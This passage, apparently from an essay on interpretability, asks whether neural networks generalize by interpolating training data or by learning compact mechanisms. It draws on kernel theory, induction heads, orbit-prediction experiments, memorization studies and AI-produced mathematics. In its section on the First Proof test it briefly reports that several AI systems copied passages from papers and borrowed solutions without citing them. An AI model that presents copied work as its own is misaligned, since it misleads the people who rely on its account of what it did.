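where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the trained function, given the network's architecture, *n* is the number of training examples, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Take a million examples, zero training error and δ = 1 percent. If the function has a description of 100,000 bits, its error on new data is at most about 19 percent. A network that has fitted a million random labels in ten classes has to hold about 3.3 million bits of information about them. The bound then comes out above 100 percent, so it guarantees nothing.

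Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that simplicity explains as much as people think. They argue that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of functions, while many newer accounts use "simplicity" for a property of the single fitted model, such as small weights, without a theorem connecting that property to generalization. Wilson's bound does apply to single models, but it holds for any ranking of models chosen in advance and guarantees little unless the trained model ranks high. It doesn't explain why training on real data so often produces a high-ranking model.

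An exact fit restricts only a network's outputs on the training inputs, so it doesn't show whether the mechanism is readable. A network that does column subtraction and one that stores a lookup table can both match the same thousand training problems. The description length in Wilson's bound looks more relevant, since a compact explanation needs a short description, but a file of 100,000 bits can be as unreadable as the weights it came from. Large language models don't reach zero training error in the strict sense, because the same opening words continue differently in different documents and no single prediction can match them all.

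### Networks as weighted sums of training examples

Local averaging is closest to what Hasson and colleagues describe, and a theorem seems to show that all networks do something like it. It concerns *kernel machines*, an older kind of model that stores training examples and predicts with

*f*(*x*) = *a*₁*K*(*x*, *x*₁) + … + *a*ₙ*K*(*x*, *x*ₙ) + *b*

The kernel *K* measures how similar two inputs are. The coefficients *a* and the constant *b* stay the same for every new input. If *K* fades with distance, only nearby examples count, and the method resembles local averaging.

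Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, showed that a network can be rewritten in nearly this form if it learns by gradient descent, the standard method of repeatedly adjusting the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Let ∇*f*(*x*) be the list of numbers that give how strongly each weight affects the output for *x*. A training step on example *i* moves the weights along ∇*f*(*x*ᵢ), by an amount that depends on the current error. The step also changes the output for *x*, in proportion to the dot product ∇*f*(*x*)·∇*f*(*x*ᵢ), which is large when the same weights matter in the same way to both inputs. If the steps are extremely small, adding them all up gives

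*f*(*x*) = *f*₀(*x*) − Σᵢ ∫ *L*′ᵢ(*t*) ∇*f*(*x*)·∇*f*(*x*ᵢ) d*t*

where *f*₀ is the untrained network and *L*′ᵢ(*t*) is the derivative of the loss on example *i* at time *t* with respect to the network's output. Domingos calls the integral of the dot product alone the *path kernel*:

*K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) = ∫ ∇*f*(*x*)·∇*f*(*x*ᵢ) d*t*

Multiplying and dividing each term by the path kernel turns the sum into the kernel-machine formula, where *a*ᵢ is an average of −*L*′ᵢ over training. Domingos took this to mean that deep networks in effect memorize their training data and compare each new input with it. He doubted that the networks discover new representations at all.

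The main objection is that the coefficients *a*ᵢ depend on the new input *x*, because *x* affects how the average weights different moments of training. In a true kernel machine the coefficients are constant, and if they could vary freely with *x*, almost any function could take this form. Domingos acknowledges the dependence in a remark after the proof. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find such coefficients hard to interpret and point out that they can be negative, unlike the weights in an average. They say that the network's rate of change at each moment of training, rather than the network itself, is exactly a kernel machine.

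The formula also covers models that don't average their training outputs. Suppose a model has one weight, *f*(*x*) = *wx*, where *w* starts at 0, and is trained on a single example, input 1 with output 2. The weight settles at 2, so for an input of 10 the model gives 20. In Domingos's formula, the 20 is the training example's contribution of 2, multiplied by ten because changing the weight changes the output ten times as much at *x* = 10 as at *x* = 1. The formula is correct, but the model doubles its input even far from its only data point, and 20 can't be an average of the training outputs because the only one is 2.

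Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) later repaired much of the mathematics in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*. They dropped the assumption of tiny steps and wrote the trained network exactly as a sum of kernel machines, one for each training step, with coefficients that do not depend on the new input. For classifiers trained with cross-entropy loss, the sum reduces to a single kernel machine. This works because they treat the log-probability as the network's output, which makes the derivative of the loss constant throughout training. The untrained network must also give the same output for every input, which they ensured by setting its last layer to zero. The learned kernels still didn't behave like local averages. In one experiment, the model was highly confident in regions far from any training point.

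Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extended the result to training on random batches and to Adam and other common optimizers. Their formula holds for the network's expected output, with a remainder that shrinks with the step size. It assumes smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. They describe a trained network as a kind of memory that retrieves stored information by similarity, but stress that inputs far apart in ordinary distance can be close in gradient space. Domingos gives the example of a sine wave, whose peaks are all close in gradient space however far apart they are along the *x*-axis.

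### Fixed and learned similarity

Whether the kernel view tells against learned mechanisms depends on where the similarity measure comes from. In one limiting case it owes nothing to the data. If a network is extremely wide and its initial weights have the usual scale, each weight barely moves during training, although the many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. Theorists call this *lazy training*. The gradients then stay almost as they were at the start, and the path kernel reduces to a fixed one, the *neural tangent kernel*:

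*K*(*x*, *x*′) = ∇*f*(*x*; θ₀)·∇*f*(*x*′; θ₀)

Here θ₀ stands for the random initial weights. Such a network is a kernel machine whose architecture sets its similarity measure before training begins.

In the opposite case, *feature learning*, the network's internal representations change to suit the task, and the kernel changes with them. Simon and colleagues show the contrast by repeating a 2019 experiment by Chizat and colleagues. A network with 200 hidden neurons was trained to imitate a "teacher" network with only three, on two-dimensional inputs. The runs differed only in a multiplier on the output. With the multiplier at 0.1, the 200 neurons' weights grew and gathered around the directions of the teacher's three neurons. At 30, the weights hardly moved from their random starting values, though the error still fell. Someone inspecting the weights would find the teacher's directions in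 the first network, but in the second they would find 200 nearly random neurons whose small adjustments add up to a good fit.

Feature learning seems to describe most networks in use better than lazy training does. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), networks in practice often operate far from the lazy limit, and learning features can greatly reduce the number of examples they need. Guo and colleagues note that the best networks outperform their fixed-kernel counterparts by wide margins. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished language model on narrower data, is close to lazy, but the features in that case come from the earlier training. Whether a network learns features also depends on how features are defined. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) defines features that evolve during training even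 in the lazy case, whereas Simon and colleagues say a network learns features only if its hidden activations change.

Domingos's doubt about learned representations is therefore justified mainly for lazy training. In other kinds of training, the network's features change as it learns, and the path kernel includes what the network has learned because it adds up gradients throughout training. Even if we call that network a kernel machine, we still have to study the kernel to find out what the network has learned.

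### An exact description that nobody can read

The blog post *Are we Making Interpretability Hard for Ourselves?* asks why researchers approximate a network from its behavior when the weights already give its exact function, and suggests studying that function directly. ReLU networks have a well-known exact description. A ReLU leaves its input unchanged when its neuron is active and outputs zero otherwise, so for any given set of active neurons, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, *f*(*x*) = *Ax* + *c*. This divides the input space into flat-sided regions, each with its own *A* and *c*, and a complete list of these regions and formulas would describe the network exactly.

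The trouble is the length of the list. Courtois and colleagues designed a network by hand to find whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. For two digits *u* and *v*, it computes

ReLU(*u* − *v*) + ReLU(*v* − *u*)

which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. The network does this for neighboring pairs, then for pairs of the results, and so on, so a string of 128 digits takes seven rounds. In each of the 64 pairs in the first round, one neuron or the other is active, depending on which input is larger. This round alone splits the space of possible inputs into 2⁶⁴ regions, or about 2 × 10¹⁹. The list would be accurate and useless, while "compare in pairs, seven times" describes the same network in five words. A very long exact description doesn't show that there is no short one.

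### Two descriptions of one network

The same is true of a sum over training examples. In another experiment, Courtois and colleagues trained a small network on 1,024 strings of 64 digits, each all zeros except for two ones. The network had to report whether position 32 lay between the ones or held one of them. They used plain gradient descent, the kind of training that Domingos's theorem covers.

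Nearest neighbors among the raw strings would help little with this task. A string with ones at positions 20 and 31 is as far from one with ones at 20 and 33 as from one with ones at 20 and 25, but only 20 and 33 have position 32 between them. Even so, the trained network was right on all 2,016 possible strings.

The network's output is then, to a close approximation, a weighted sum over its 1,024 training examples. It is also the answer to a one-line question about two positions, and only this second description would let a person predict the output without a computer. Courtois and colleagues found that kernel similarity was highest between strings that shared exactly one of their two ones, but they could learn little more from the kernel about how the network distinguished the cases.

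They concluded from the perfect score that the network had found an optimal algorithm. The score shows only that the one-line rule describes the network's behavior. A lookup table with 2,016 entries would have scored the same. To find out whether anything inside the network represents the two positions and compares them with 32, someone would have to ablate or patch its parts. Domingos's formula can't answer this question, because it relates the final output to the history of training and doesn't describe what any neuron does. Proving that a network is a weighted sum of its training examples therefore doesn't rule out a readable mechanism.

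### The sense the argument needs

The direct-fit argument is that networks generalize by interpolating, and that interpolating needs no general rule. Of the three senses of interpolation, only local averaging could still make the first claim true. The convex-hull sense makes it false for image classifiers, which do well on test images outside the hull of the training images. Zero training error can't explain how networks generalize, because networks that fit random labels reach it too.

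Local averaging needs no general rule if it uses a generic measure of similarity, such as the pixel-by-pixel distance between images or a kernel fixed before training. But most successful networks learn their features, so it is doubtful that they average in this way. The claim that networks average locally is much easier to defend if the measure of similarity can be learned, but then it no longer follows that they need no general rule. Suppose a network represents lists of digits so that two lists are close together exactly when their sums are both even or both odd. Averaging over the nearest training examples would then correctly classify every list's sum as even or odd, and the general rule would be in the measure of similarity.

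## Whether models go beyond their training data

Suppose a network generalizes by averaging over similar training examples, and its measure of similarity contains no rule for the task. It should then do well on inputs close to its training examples and badly on inputs far from them. Researchers can test this without examining the network's internals, provided they decide in advance which inputs count as far.

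### Degrees of novelty

A subtraction problem with numbers under 1,000 that is missing from the training data is a new input of a familiar kind. The data includes all the problems close to it, so a right answer is very little evidence about the model's method. A word problem that requires subtracting and then converting miles to kilometers may be a new combination of familiar skills, and handling such problems is called *compositional generalization*. If a model was trained only on numbers of up to ten digits, a subtraction with 200-digit numbers is outside the range of its data. Solving it is called *length generalization*, because the model has to run the same steps for longer.

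The direct-fit view predicts that a model will solve the missing three-digit problem and fail on the 200-digit one. Its prediction for combinations of skills is less clear. They could count as interpolation because each skill is common in the training data, but a thousand skills give 10¹⁵ possible sequences of five, far more than a training set of trillions of tokens can contain. A model that handles most of these sequences must have some general way of combining skills.

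It is also hard to know what is new to a language model. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues point out in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) that benchmark questions often appear in the training data, and that even reworded copies can affect scores. The more convincing tests therefore use random sequences, simulated worlds, or problems that nobody had solved.

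### Copying random tokens

If 25 tokens are drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 and then repeated in the same order, the training data almost certainly contain neither the resulting sequence nor anything close to it, because there are about 3 × 10¹¹⁷ such sequences. No model can predict the first 25 tokens, but language models do well on the repetition. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) connected this ability to *induction heads*, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it.

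Suppose the sequence contains "river seven gravel", and the model has just read "river seven" for the second time. The two heads that continue A B C A B with C work here as follows:

1. In an earlier layer, a head at each position attends to the position just before it and copies in that token's identity. The vector at "gravel" now also carries the information "the token before me was *seven*".
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current position *i* with each earlier position *j*. It multiplies the two vectors by separate weight matrices and takes the dot product, (*W*_Q *h*ᵢ)·(*W*_K *h*ⱼ). Training has set these matrices so that "I am *seven*" at *i* matches "the token before me was *seven*" at *j*. Most of the attention therefore goes to "gravel".
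3. The head copies the identity of the token it found, which raises the score of "gravel" as the next token.

Nothing in these steps depends on which tokens they are. The same weights work for any word whose vector the model has learned.

An induction head performs local averaging, since its attention shares sum to one and are largest for the best match, but the examples it averages over are in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues describe it as induction "over the context, rather than over the training data". A defender of the direct-fit view could cite the averaging as support, but training put a short lookup procedure into the weights, and that is the kind of general rule direct fit is supposed not to need.

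The test is only partly novel. Every token in it is familiar, and copying is a familiar skill applied to unfamiliar material, since ordinary text is full of repeated names and phrases. Olsson and colleagues also note that the heads work on unusual text only as long as patterns from early in the context continue later.

Their causal evidence was strongest for small models without MLPs. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tests larger models on artificial token sequences whose patterns the models had to learn from the prompt. When the researchers set the output of every induction head to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance, so it could still do part of the task without induction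 heads.

The mechanism can also be simple at the level of weights. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a minimal version of the task in a modified transformer. They proved that the weights stay within a 19-dimensional subspace throughout training, and found that changes along only three of those dimensions account for the emergence of the induction head.

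### Planetary orbits without Newton's law

A model can succeed on new inputs without learning such a general rule. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns, about 20 billion tokens, to predict the planets' next positions. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

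Newton's law would give the same orbits and much else besides. It makes the force between a planet and its sun

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a model which had learned this law should need very little further training to predict forces. They gave it 1 percent of the true forces in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program that searches for formulas to describe its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which leaves out distance altogether. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

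Those five formulas suggest that no single law described the model's predictions, but they don't show that the network stored five laws. A formula search returns a formula even when there is no law to find, and cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) only ranges from 0.54 to 1, so it is not far from a constant guess. Vafa and colleagues also tested how the model learned a new task, not what it computed while predicting orbits, and they write only that it extrapolates "as if" it had a different law for each sample.

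The researchers found a similar gap with the board game Othello. Models trained on move sequences nearly always chose legal moves, but their reconstructions of the board were often wrong. The wrong boards frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right ones, which suggests the models had learned little about the board beyond what training rewarded.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for the failure with orbits. The first is how Vafa and colleagues turned positions into tokens. They cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own randomly initialized vector, so at the start of training, the vectors for neighboring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training, the best linear readout of position from these vectors had an *R*² of only about 0.86. A network with such imprecise information about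 position can hardly compute *r*. When Liu and colleagues used numerical coordinates instead, predictions improved, but the network still did not represent forces precisely.

The other reason was how much of the past the network could see. Over a short interval Δ*t*, Newtonian motion follows

*r*(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2*r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* − Δ*t*) + *a*(*t*)Δ*t*²

where *r* is now the planet's position and *a* its acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A network that sees only the last two positions needs the acceleration to predict the next one. A network that sees 100 can instead work out which ellipse the planet is on and continue along it, as Kepler did before Newton. Liu and colleagues looked for linear readouts of both kinds of quantity:

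| Positions visible to the network | *R*² for forces | *R*² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the longer view also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

This changes what the orbit experiment means for interpretability, because a network that misses Newton's law can still have learned another law. A few numbers define an ellipse, so "fit the ellipse and follow it" is a compact explanation, even though it covers fewer situations than Newton's. It is less certain that the network works this way. A linear readout shows that the information is present, but nobody has yet shown by patching that the network uses it to predict. Liu and colleagues also used a simpler setting, with one planet and a fixed sun, so the network of Vafa and colleagues may have done something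 else.

### The documents behind a reasoning answer

For language models, researchers can approach the question from the side of the training data, by asking which documents an answer depends on. The ideal experiment would remove one document, retrain the model and see how the probability of its answer changes. That would take a full training run per document, so Ruis and colleagues used an estimate called an *influence function*:

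influence of document *x* = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*)

Here ∇*f*(θ) gives the effect of each weight on the log-probability of the answer, ∇*L*(*x*) gives its effect on the training loss for the document, and *H* is a matrix that accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrain the weights. Like Domingos's path kernel, the formula compares gradients, but only at the end of training.

Ruis and colleagues studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions were simple, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving a linear equation.

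For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55 percent of the time with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger. For the reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4 percent and zero. The sample did contain some of the relevant material, since the researchers found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents outside the top 500.

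Documents about method did matter. A document that influenced one slope question tended to influence the others too, even though the questions used different numbers. Documents that gave the formula for a slope, in algebra or in code, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. Control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly lacked this shared influence, though some of the correlation came from the layout of the solutions.

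The main weakness is that the sample held only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the training data, so the models could in principle have relied on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for sums with small numbers, which seems right. They also ignored the later fine-tuning, and they held the attention layers fixed, so their analysis leaves out the part of the network where copying happens.

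Their result makes it hard to argue that these models solve such problems by retrieving stored cases. It doesn't show that they run a clean procedure, because thousands of worked examples could equally well have strengthened a large collection of heuristics. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) goes further than estimating influence by changing the training data. It reports that training models on sequences generated by explicit algorithms improved particular reasoning skills, depending on the kind of sequence.

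### Research mathematics in 2026

Open problems in mathematics are a much harder test than familiar tasks such as slopes and small sums, because the answers can't have been in the training data.

In October 2026, one of OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension, as the company announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The conjecture dates from 1991 and concerns waves, which can focus very sharply but only briefly, so the focusing is usually far weaker than at its peak. It implies the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. Mathematicians had already proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019 and the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. Yang (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* that the key to the general proof was a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation.

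Five months earlier, another OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about unit distances. Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and expected the number to grow only slightly faster than *n*. The model found arrangements with more such pairs than he expected. OpenAI describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model, not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. In a comment published by OpenAI, the mathematician Noga Alon called the answer surprising and praised the clever use of fairly sophisticated tools from algebraic number theory.

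Neither result can be explained as a model reproducing a known answer. In the unit-distance case, most mathematicians who had written about the problem expected the conjecture to be true, so blending their writing would have pointed toward the wrong answer. Blending is also unlikely to produce a proof, because a single false step invalidates a proof and a blend of two valid proofs is normally not a proof.

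These results could still come from recombining known techniques. Algebraic number theory was an established field long before a model applied it to points in a plane. In a third result, from October, an OpenAI model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Nobody had before excluded zeros from any strip of fixed width inside the region where they could lie. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer write in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the 199-page paper with the proof contains a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but explicitly presents its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible.

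Much of the best human mathematics also recombines existing ideas. Every proof is a new arrangement of accepted steps, so saying that a model "only recombined" what it had learned rules out nothing unless we specify how large and how closely related the pieces were. The combining matters for the direct-fit argument because similarity to past examples does not by itself explain how a system can join two methods nobody had joined before and get a hundred pages of details right.

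Some evidence suggests that models still do worse on problems further from the published literature. First Proof, a test run in June 2026, used ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published, which makes it a fairly clean test of new combinations. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best of four entries solved six or seven. *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (Wang, 2026) reports that Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, thought the unsolved problems lay further from published work, both in their subject and in the ideas their proofs needed, but were not necessarily harder. Several systems also borrowed solutions to similar problems and copied some passages from papers sentence by sentence, without citing them.

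The direct-fit view would predict this pattern. But ten problems are few, and Williams judged their distance after seeing the results. The systems were also weaker than later ones. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to a model, and its October 6 release covered 372 of them. Leech and colleagues report that, by OpenAI's own count, the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372. A proper test would need a measure of how far the solved and unsolved problems lie from earlier work, and nobody has published one.

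The search for unusual elliptic curves shows a different limit. These curves have the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, and a curve's *rank* measures how many independent families of fractional solutions it has. Between August and November 2026, people working with AI raised the record rank from 29 to 32 after checking roughly 10¹⁹ curves. All the new curves came from a technique that Noam Elkies introduced in 2006, which depends on choosing the right slices of a particular kind of surface. "Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits", an article in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, quotes one of the record holders, Lewis Combes, who sees no hint that anyone, human or computer, has a method for reaching arbitrarily high ranks. AI extended a human idea by brute search, but this would be stronger evidence against the models if mathematicians had found such a method themselves.

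### One pass and many steps

Hasson and colleagues described networks that take an input and return an output in one go. A language model working on a proof makes one forward pass (one trip through all its layers) for every token it writes. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that the October results took between 1 and 20 million tokens each.

A single pass has a fixed depth. A model with 80 layers performs 80 rounds of attention and MLP computation to produce each token, whether the question is easy or hard. For tasks that need more sequential steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results.

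In the earlier example of deciding whether a string of digits contains an odd number of ones, a model could go through the string one digit at a time and write "odd" or "even" after each. Each pass then has only four possible cases, since the count so far is odd or even and the next digit is zero or one, so a lookup table with four entries would be enough. Each pass stays well inside the interpolation zone, but together the passes carry out a general rule. They give the right answer for strings of any length, including strings far longer than any in the training data, as long as the model can keep track of its place in the string.

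So both sides can be right about the same system. Direct fit could describe what happens within a forward pass and still be a poor description of what the model achieves over a thousand passes. The finding of Ruis and colleagues is consistent with this, because they measured influence on complete step-by-step solutions, and the documents supplied the order of the steps.

Errors accumulate over a chain of steps. If each step is right with probability 0.999, a chain of 1,000 steps is entirely right only 37 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues' network predicted a planet's next position well, but when it had to continue from its own predictions, small errors grew until the planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. The network had never trained on slightly wrong positions like the ones it produced. Adding random noise to the positions during training largely fixed the problem,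 because the network learned to recover from small mistakes. A model that writes proofs can also go back and check earlier steps, and a program such as Lean can reject an invalid step.

Explaining one pass therefore explains only part of the result. In the odd-or-even example, someone who studied the weights would find a four-entry table and a mechanism for locating the next digit. The rule that makes the model right on long strings is visible in the text it writes. Researchers would still have to check that the model relies on that text. Much as in activation patching, they can change one written "odd" to "even" and see whether the final answer flips. If it doesn't, the model is getting its answer some other way than from the written steps.

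Outsiders can rarely attempt this for the mathematics of 2026. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of the October results came with the prompts and a summary of what the model had tried. The finished proof is a poor substitute for these. Henry Yuen, who works on quantum complexity theory, writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the main technical idea of one AI-written proof appeared without comment deep in the paper, after pages of routine preparation. There was a version checked in Lean, but Yuen found that it gave no understanding.

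Even a complete record of a model's written reasoning would not fully explain why it took each step. In a long search for a proof, the text shows which idea the model tried next, but the model chooses that idea within individual forward passes. If it chooses by a short rule, researchers may be able to find that rule. But if it chooses by resemblance to thousands of past proofs, there might be no compact explanation for the choice, even if every written step is readable.

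## Memorization and generalization in the same network

A language model can use the same weights to solve an equation that was not in its training data and to recite a speech from that data word for word. A large network therefore probably mixes general procedures with stored cases, and how much it stores matters for interpretability. If memorization is only a side effect of careless training, better training might produce networks that contain little except rules. But if accurate prediction requires memorization, every good network will have a part whose explanation is as long as a list of cases.

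### Rare cases

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that accurate prediction requires memorization when rare cases make up a large share of the data. Photographs of birds, for example, show a few common species in common poses and many unusual combinations of species, angle and background. Each unusual combination is rare, but together they make up a large share of the images a bird classifier has to label. Statisticians call this a *long-tailed* distribution. Even a large training set drawn from it has many examples that are the only one of their kind.

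Suppose a training set has 10,000 bird photographs, and 1,000 of them are each the only example of their kind. Half of these 1,000 belong to kinds that each make up one in 10,000 of all bird photographs. The other half are freak cases that each make up one in a million. If the learner stores the labels of the first 500, it can correctly label new photographs of those kinds, which add up to 5 percent of all bird photographs. Storing the other 500 labels gains at most 0.05 percent. The learner can't tell from a single photograph how common its kind is, so it has to store all 1,000 labels to get the 5 percent.

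Feldman's theorem turns this into a lower bound:

average error ≥ best possible error + τ × (expected number of one-of-a-kind training examples that the learner gets wrong)

Here τ is the expected frequency of a kind, given that it appeared exactly once in training. Feldman works out a case with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17 percent of the examples are then the only ones of their kind, and τ is about 0.47/50,000. A learner that fails to fit these examples loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy, which is large compared with the best possible error rate of about 15 percent with ten classes.

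The same reasoning explains why networks fit wrong labels. If someone has mislabeled the only photograph of its kind, nothing else in the data contradicts the label, so the learner has the best chance of being right if it stores it. If the photograph is of a common kind, the other examples outweigh the wrong label.

Feldman measures the memorization of example *i* by how much the learner depends on having seen it:

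mem(*i*) = P(right on *i* after training on all the data) − P(right on *i* after training without *i*)

This sense of memorization is broader than storing information that does not help with other examples. In Feldman's account, storing a label is worthwhile because it helps with other inputs of the same rare kind. It amounts to local averaging over a single neighbor, and Feldman says that nearest-neighbor methods fit the argument most naturally. This gives the direct-fit view some support that the evidence on interpolation did not provide.

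But the argument applies only to labels that the rest of the data don't determine. A learner that can subtract doesn't need to store a subtraction problem it saw once. Data about other birds or countries, however, don't determine what a rare bird species looks like or what a small country's capital is called.

### Retraining without particular photographs

Testing the theory directly would take millions of training runs, because a network would have to be retrained several times for each training example, with that example left out. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, reduced this to thousands of runs by training each image classifier on a random 70 percent of the data. For any photograph, they could then compare the networks trained on it with those trained without it.

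On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, about 32 percent of the training examples had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. This modest difference suggests that many of the memorized labels did little to help the network classify new images. The theory predicts this, since the learner has to store useless cases along with useful ones.

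The stronger evidence comes from pairs in which one memorized training image clearly improved accuracy on one test image. Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The pairs involved 888 test images, 774 of which were helped this much by only one training image. When Feldman and Zhang retrained without the training images in these pairs, accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72 to 45 percent and hardly changed on the rest. Some pairs were near-duplicates, which is a flaw in the dataset, but most showed similar-looking objects in different photographs.

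To find where the memorization happens, they took a network trained on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except its last layer, and trained only that layer on random subsets. Only 38 training images counted as memorized, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The frozen layers had already placed the odd images close to ordinary ones of the same class. So a learned measure of similarity can contain a general rule or thousands of exceptions, and a researcher can't tell which just by knowing that the last layer compares neighbors.

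The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that later work found similar effects in language tasks, but says it is unclear how far the theorems apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorization also lets a network combine rare things it has memorized when they appear together in a new input.

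### How many bits a model can hold

A network can store only a limited amount, and Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that limit in *How much do language models memorize?*. Storage is hard to separate from skill, because a model that correctly completes "2¹⁰⁰ =" may have stored the answer or calculated it. They removed this problem by training models on random tokens, where there is nothing to learn except the sequences themselves.

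They drew each token from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits of information, and a sequence of 64 tokens carried 704. A trained model that assigns a sequence a high probability makes it possible to write the sequence down in fewer bits. The saving is the amount stored:

bits stored = bits in the data − bits needed to encode the data with the model's help

As the researchers increased the amount of data, the number of bits stored rose and then leveled off. One model with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 of the random sequences. Across models from about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, the limit was roughly 3.6 bits per parameter. It averaged 3.51 with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so most of the bits in a weight do not seem to be used for storage.

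This figure is a lower bound, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data. It also varies between setups. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, used the same general method on small transformers with a different design and training procedure, and got about 0.8 bits per parameter.

Even at the higher figure, a model's capacity is small compared with current training sets. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. If 3.6 bits per parameter holds at that size, the model can store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token. Even if learning the general patterns of language reduced the storage needed to 3 bits per token, the model would run out of capacity after about 10 billion tokens, less than a tenth of a percent of the data. Such a model can't be a table of its training examples.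 This is consistent with the direct-fit view, but it rules out the extreme case in which a full explanation would have to be as long as the training data.

Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with ordinary web text, after removing duplicates. Models trained on few documents could complete all of them from their openings, but models trained on many completed those documents no more often than ones they had never seen. So a model can reproduce a passage from its training data without having stored it, because some passages are easy to predict.

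### Training examples as features

Capacity measurements don't show what stored data look like inside a network. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of this question. It used the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, which compresses features into a few dimensions and then reconstructs them. Elhage and colleagues had trained the network on unlimited data, whereas Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained it repeatedly on the same limited set of examples. Each input contained about ten of 10,000 possible features, and the network had only two dimensions to represent them.

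With few training examples, the directions of the features were scattered irregularly, but the examples themselves, when plotted, were spaced evenly around a circle, like the corners of a regular polygon. The network was treating each example as a feature. With many thousands of examples, five real features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the other 9,995. At dataset sizes in between, neither plot showed a regular pattern, and the error on new data peaked, as in double descent.

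The first network had a structure whose units were examples. Someone who searched it for general features would have found a mess and might have decided that it had no readable structure.

In follow-up experiments included in the paper, Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, found that general features appeared once each feature had occurred about ten times in the data, at least in the smallest networks. In another run, one example appeared five times in a training set of 30,000. The network represented that example at one corner of the pentagon and general features at the other four. So even a network with two dimensions can represent a memorized example and general features at the same time.

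Henighan and colleagues called their theory "naive" and asked whether it would carry over to real models. They returned to the messy middle range in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023). *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) treats the mixture of memorization and generalization mathematically, using a network that must learn a rule and a set of random exceptions together. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes a training method called memorization sinks, which gives each training sequence its own set of neurons to activate. Memorized text then tends to collect in those neurons, where engineers can remove it with less harm to the rest of the model.

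### Sharp for one example, flat on average

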